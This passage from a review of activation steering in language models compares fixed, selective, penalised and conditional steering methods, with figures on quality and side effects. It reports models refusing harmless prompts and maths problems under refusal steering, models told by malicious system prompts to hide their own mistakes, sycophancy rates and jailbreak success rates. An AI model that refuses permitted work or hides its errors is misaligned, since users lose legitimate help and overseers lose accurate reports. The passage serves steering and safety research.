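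The number of examples used to build a vector also affects how strongly it can be applied. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths before quality collapsed. The extra examples probably average out more of the vector's irrelevant content, so less of the steering affects things other than the trait.

### One vector that steers four tasks

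Changing the strength α can change which task a vector steers a model towards, although all these comparisons treat a higher α as producing more of the same behaviour and more side effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector v and four strengths so that each product, from α₁v to α₄v, steers a model towards a different task and only that task. One task is to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

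According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents high-level concepts as directions among its activations. In a common version, a longer vector in a given direction means the concept is more strongly present, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's four-task vector is a counterexample to the claim about length. As a counterexample to the claim about addition, he trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

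If a direction can represent different things at different strengths, a test at one strength is weak evidence about another. Summarising results across strengths can also hide side effects. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores, so their method would record no side effect if the scores at five evenly spaced strengths were 2.5, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5. The slope would be zero, although strong steering either way raised the score by half a point.

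Hewitt interprets his results as evidence that models process directions in a highly nonlinear way. Some changes of this kind occur even when the vector changes each logit in proportion to α. In the example about the plan, the most likely word is "good" without steering, "risky" at a strength of 1 and "doomed" at 2. However, all the words favoured by the vector in that example belong to one concept, whereas Hewitt's vector switches between whole tasks.

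Hewitt used an optimiser to search the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions, for a vector with this unusual property. Finding one proves that such vectors exist in the model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary steering vectors have the same property. A difference-of-means vector is computed from examples of one behaviour and their opposites, and nothing in that method selects for a second behaviour at twice the strength.

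Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to regard averages of activations as more natural, and he asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. He also points out that trained vectors often steer better with less loss of quality. This is a fair answer to the claim that only averaged vectors count as evidence about the hypothesis. It doesn't show how common the effect is, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear.

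The evidence on ordinary vectors is mixed. In the tests on eleven models, the share of replies containing the target concept mostly increased with strength, with no sign that a different concept replaced it. But a vector can produce its target reliably without corresponding to a single concept inside the model. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took vectors from four steering methods for 950 concepts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and broke each one down into features that an algorithm had found in the model. The feature for the vector's own concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than chance would predict. The test is not conclusive, because the algorithm's features may not be the right units.

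Tan and colleagues found variation between prompts, which raises a similar doubt even at a fixed strength. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, argues that such variation doesn't fit the view that a concept has the same direction in every context. A thorough test of an ordinary vector would therefore score many behaviours on varied prompts at several strengths, and report the full curve of scores against strength for each behaviour.

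## Attempts to confine steering to where it is needed

Most of the experiments so far added the same vector at the same strength to every token. If the side effects come from this uniformity, steering only some tokens or prompts should avoid many of those effects and keep the targeted behaviour. But if they come from the vector's direction, reducing them should also weaken the targeted behaviour.

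### Moving activations to a target value

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues compare steering by a fixed amount with two selective methods that use the same direction. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen a malicious system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. It told the model either to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive of distressed users. They then tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion.

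For each behaviour, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the activations of good replies from those of bad ones. It supplies a direction v̂ of length one and a threshold m. An activation's position along the direction is its projection, ρ = h · v̂, and the selective methods act only on tokens with ρ below m:

fixed push: h′ = h + αv

target method: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

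The vector v points along v̂, and its length is the gap between the average projections of good and bad replies. The target is s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the good replies' projections.

Suppose bad replies average 2, good replies average 8 and the threshold is 5. With α at 1 for the fixed push, 0 for the target method and 1 for the mirror method, three tokens would move as follows:

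| Projection before | Fixed push | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 9 |

The fixed push moves the third token far beyond the normal range, although it needed no correction. The selective methods leave it alone.

In practice, the researchers used much stronger settings. When steering for honesty, they set the target 36 standard deviations above the good replies' mean. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. They ran the mirror method at a strength of 4, which moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it. Both methods therefore push only selected tokens, but they may push those tokens hard.

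An LLM judge scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama, whose unsteered MMLU accuracy was 82.2%:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| With fixed push | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
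| With target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| With mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The coherence scores are close partly because the researchers chose settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The methods differ more on MMLU. The mirror method preserved the most knowledge, but it also restored the least honesty, so some of its advantage may come from steering less.

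A third behaviour, toxicity, gives a fairer comparison. Steering Llama against it raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0 with the fixed push, 83.1 with the target method and 79.0 with the mirror method. A judge then compared steered and unsteered replies to ordinary instructions, where a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. At the strength that produced the 85.0, replies steered with the fixed push won only 6% of comparisons. Across all strengths tested, the win rate was 44% to 51% with the target method and 49% to 53% with the mirror method. The two tests steered slightly different layers, but a gap this large is good evidence that much of the damage came from pushing tokens that didn't need it.

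The selective methods depend on a well-placed threshold. With honesty steering, the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, more than the fixed push did. Herbster and colleagues explain that neutral text often fell below the honesty threshold in Llama, so the method corrected tokens that weren't dishonest. The same method lowered Qwen's score by only about 0.6 points.

### Activation change, length and wording

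The fixed push moved Llama's activations steadily further along the steering direction as its strength increased. The selective methods moved them about a third as far under honesty steering and orders of magnitude less under compassion steering.

The selective methods also changed length less. Under compassion steering, the fixed push raised Llama's replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above, while the selective methods kept them at or below their normal length. This increase occurred at twice the strength the researchers chose for their main comparison. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of the long replies probably did not end on their own. Honesty steering did not change the length of Llama's replies much, and the fixed push did not lengthen Qwen's.

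In ten-turn conversations about distressing problems, the fixed push also made Llama repeat itself. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method.

However, a small change in activations doesn't guarantee normal wording. In Qwen, replies from both selective methods had a much higher cross-entropy than the model's normal replies. Under honesty steering, their cross-entropy was close to that of the replies to the malicious prompt.

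Steering fewer positions can also weaken the intended effect. When the researchers applied the fixed push only to the tokens Llama generated, not to the prompt, its honesty score fell from 75 to 38 and its compassion score from 78 to 62. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins.

With the selective methods, steering affects fewer positions. It also affects fewer prompts, since an ordinary prompt may have few tokens below the threshold. Unlike the Copenhagen researchers' second vector, these methods do not protect a particular property of the prose. Herbster and colleagues did not score formality, hedging or similar properties, so the replies that needed correction may have changed in style as much as they would under constant steering.

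### Penalising changes in probability

In Minimally Invasive Steering, Entesari and colleagues search for a separate vector at each position of a reply and add it just before the model computes the logits. The search penalises vectors that change the token probabilities too much.

A penalty on the length of a steering vector can be the same for two vectors that have different effects. In the example of "The plan sounds", the probabilities are 67% for "good", 24% for "risky" and 9% for "odd". One vector might raise all three logits by 1, which cancels in the softmax and changes nothing. Another vector of the same length might raise only the logit for "risky" by 1, which increases its probability from 24% to 47%.

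The method instead maximises

average reward − λ × ½ Σₜ Var(Wuₜ)

Here Wuₜ is the list of logit changes at position t, and Var is their variance under the original model's probabilities, as in the half-variance rule for KL divergence. λ is the weight of the penalty. The first vector has a variance of zero, so its penalty is zero. When steering changes only one token's logit, the penalty is highest if that token has a probability of about one half.

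That rule holds only for small pushes. If the vector raises only the logit of "risky", half the variance and the KL divergence compare as follows:

| Increase in logit | Half the variance | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00092 | 0.00096 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.29 |

The variance grows with the square of the push. The approximation assumes the original probabilities still apply, but a large push changes them. At a push of 1 the approximation is too low, and at 5 it is far too high because "risky" already has a probability of 98% and can't rise much further.

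Entesari and colleagues make a second approximation by estimating the variance from text that the unsteered model wrote. They prove that as the vectors get smaller, the error in the penalty's gradient, which guides the search, shrinks with the square of their size, but this doesn't guarantee a small error for large vectors.

### Reward, quality and measured drift

The search starts with all vectors set to zero. In each round the model writes several replies, a program scores them, and the method adjusts the vectors to favour the higher-scoring replies. It returns the best reply from any round. The researchers compared this with Best-of-N, which samples the same number of replies from the unsteered model and returns the best. Both methods used 256 replies per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

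On 500 prompts from a set of human preferences, with Best-of-N first and steering second, the averages were:

| Model | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion | 8.70 → 9.29 | 0.688 → 0.719 | 0.671 → 0.654 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.10 → 9.56 | 0.721 → 0.728 | 0.632 → 0.632 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.78 → 10.80 | 0.700 → 0.716 | 0.671 → 0.672 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 9.81 → 10.25 | 0.718 → 0.735 | 0.636 → 0.636 |

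Reward rose in every model, but the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of that reward model. A programming test avoids this problem because its reward is the share of unit tests a program passes. Steering raised that share from 70.3% to 73.9% for LFM2.5 and from 73.9% to 76.1% for Gemma, and left it at 73.3% for Llama.

Diversity falls when a reply repeats short word sequences, and coherence is the embedding similarity between prompt and reply. These scores suggest that the replies stayed on topic and did not become repetitive. A reply could become more formal or confident without changing either score.

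The researchers also measured drift directly, as the KL divergence summed over each reply, for 100 prompts and the smallest model:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally Invasive Steering | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Same search without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Same search with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | not given |

The variance penalty cut drift by 71% without reducing reward, which suggests that much of the change in probabilities without the penalty was unnecessary. The penalty shortened the vectors by only 28%. By the small-push rule, that shortening alone would have cut drift by about half. The penalty therefore probably changed the vectors' directions too, although the rule is less reliable for pushes this large.

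"Minimally invasive" is still a relative description. Replies had at most 512 tokens, so a total divergence of 47.5 means an average of at least 0.09 per token, not far below the effect of raising "risky" by 1 in the example. Best-of-N with 256 samples must diverge much less, by at most ln 256, or about 5.5, because no reply can be more than 256 times as likely to be returned as to appear in a single draw.

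The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured the 47.5 on the unsteered model's replies, while the sequence-level rule requires replies from the steered model. They caution that their results cover only the settings they tested, so a weaker penalty on vector length might have given a higher reward.

The variance penalty limits the total change in probabilities across the positions of a reply. Like KL divergence, it does not account for meaning. The researchers did not count changed words. The search starts again for every prompt, so it produces no fixed vector that they could test on other prompts.

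### Training a model to ignore the vector on ordinary prompts

An earlier method changes the model instead of the push. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to minimise

average over v of KL(trained model with v ‖ original model without v)

on 200,000 examples from a set of ordinary conversations. They varied the vector and its strength at random during training. Since the training prompts were ordinary, the model could learn to resist steering on those prompts and still respond to it on others, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

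They then steered both versions towards refusing harmful requests. Quality is the score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks:

| Strength | Quality, original | Quality, trained | Jailbreaks that worked, original | Jailbreaks that worked, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 17.6% |

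The training removed most of the loss in quality at a steering strength of 0.5, but only about a quarter of it at 0.75. The intended effect was small throughout. Stickland and colleagues report larger reductions in jailbreaks, but these required further fine-tuning on harmlessness data.

The method did better against sycophancy, which the training had not targeted. In the trained model, steering cut the share of questions on which the model chose the answer a user had suggested from 68% to 35%, while quality barely changed (6.63 to 6.61). But steering the original model also reduced quality only slightly, from 6.53 to 6.45, as the share fell from 71% to 41%, so the training had few side effects to remove.

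This method is meant to narrow the range of prompts that steering affects. Its training objective compares token probabilities, so in principle it protects wording and style as well as quality on ordinary prompts. However, Stickland and colleagues tested mainly quality and accuracy, so it is unclear how much the wording still changed.

### Steering only chosen prompts

A simpler way to protect ordinary prompts is not to steer them. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses a second vector c to determine whether to apply the steering vector. As *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes it, CAST computes the cosine similarity between c and the model's activations while the model processes the prompt. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST steers the entire reply; otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged.

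CAST therefore limits which prompts are steered, but not which positions or properties change once steering is on. Its success depends on how well it sorts the prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that when CAST was set up to refuse harmful requests, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell to 0% in every model tested. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, CAST's threshold classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to solve them.

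Conditional steering can also fail to switch on when it is needed. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST often failed to switch on in a small Gemma model, so it did no damage but hardly reduced toxicity. Stickland and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered only prompts that a separate safety classifier had flagged. The classifier judged all the MT-Bench prompts safe, so the quality score returned to exactly the original model's 6.53. But it flagged only about 70% of the prompts in their jailbreak test, and the share of successful attacks rose from 19.3% to 20.0%, almost the unsteered rate.

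Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, provide an independent test on prompts close to the threshold. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They then generated variants of each request, along with ten harmless prompts that shared either its structure or its key words. Without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts and answered 97% to 99% of the harmless ones. In this table, the first figure is for steering every prompt and the second for CAST:

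| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 96% → 83% | 67% → 82% | −20.8 → −3.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 90% → 68% | 63% → 91% | −21.6 → −1.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 88% → 82% | 48% → 71% | −6.2 → −0.1 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 87% → 59% | 28% → 77% | −17.2 → −0.5 |

CAST greatly reduced the side effects in all four models, and in Llama it kept most of the intended effect. With CAST, Llama still refused 29% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 3% without steering, although its MMLU score hardly changed. MMLU includes mathematics, so CAST's small losses on MMLU suggest that its failure on maths problems depends on the choice of threshold.

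Canesse and colleagues also tested AlphaSteer's own method, which learns how strongly to push under a constraint meant to preserve the model's usefulness. With AlphaSteer, Gemma answered 95% of the harmless prompts, compared with 77% under CAST, but its MMLU score fell by 10.2 points, compared with 0.5 under CAST. AlphaSteer therefore seems to affect the model less than CAST does on prompts that resemble harmful requests, but more on exam questions.
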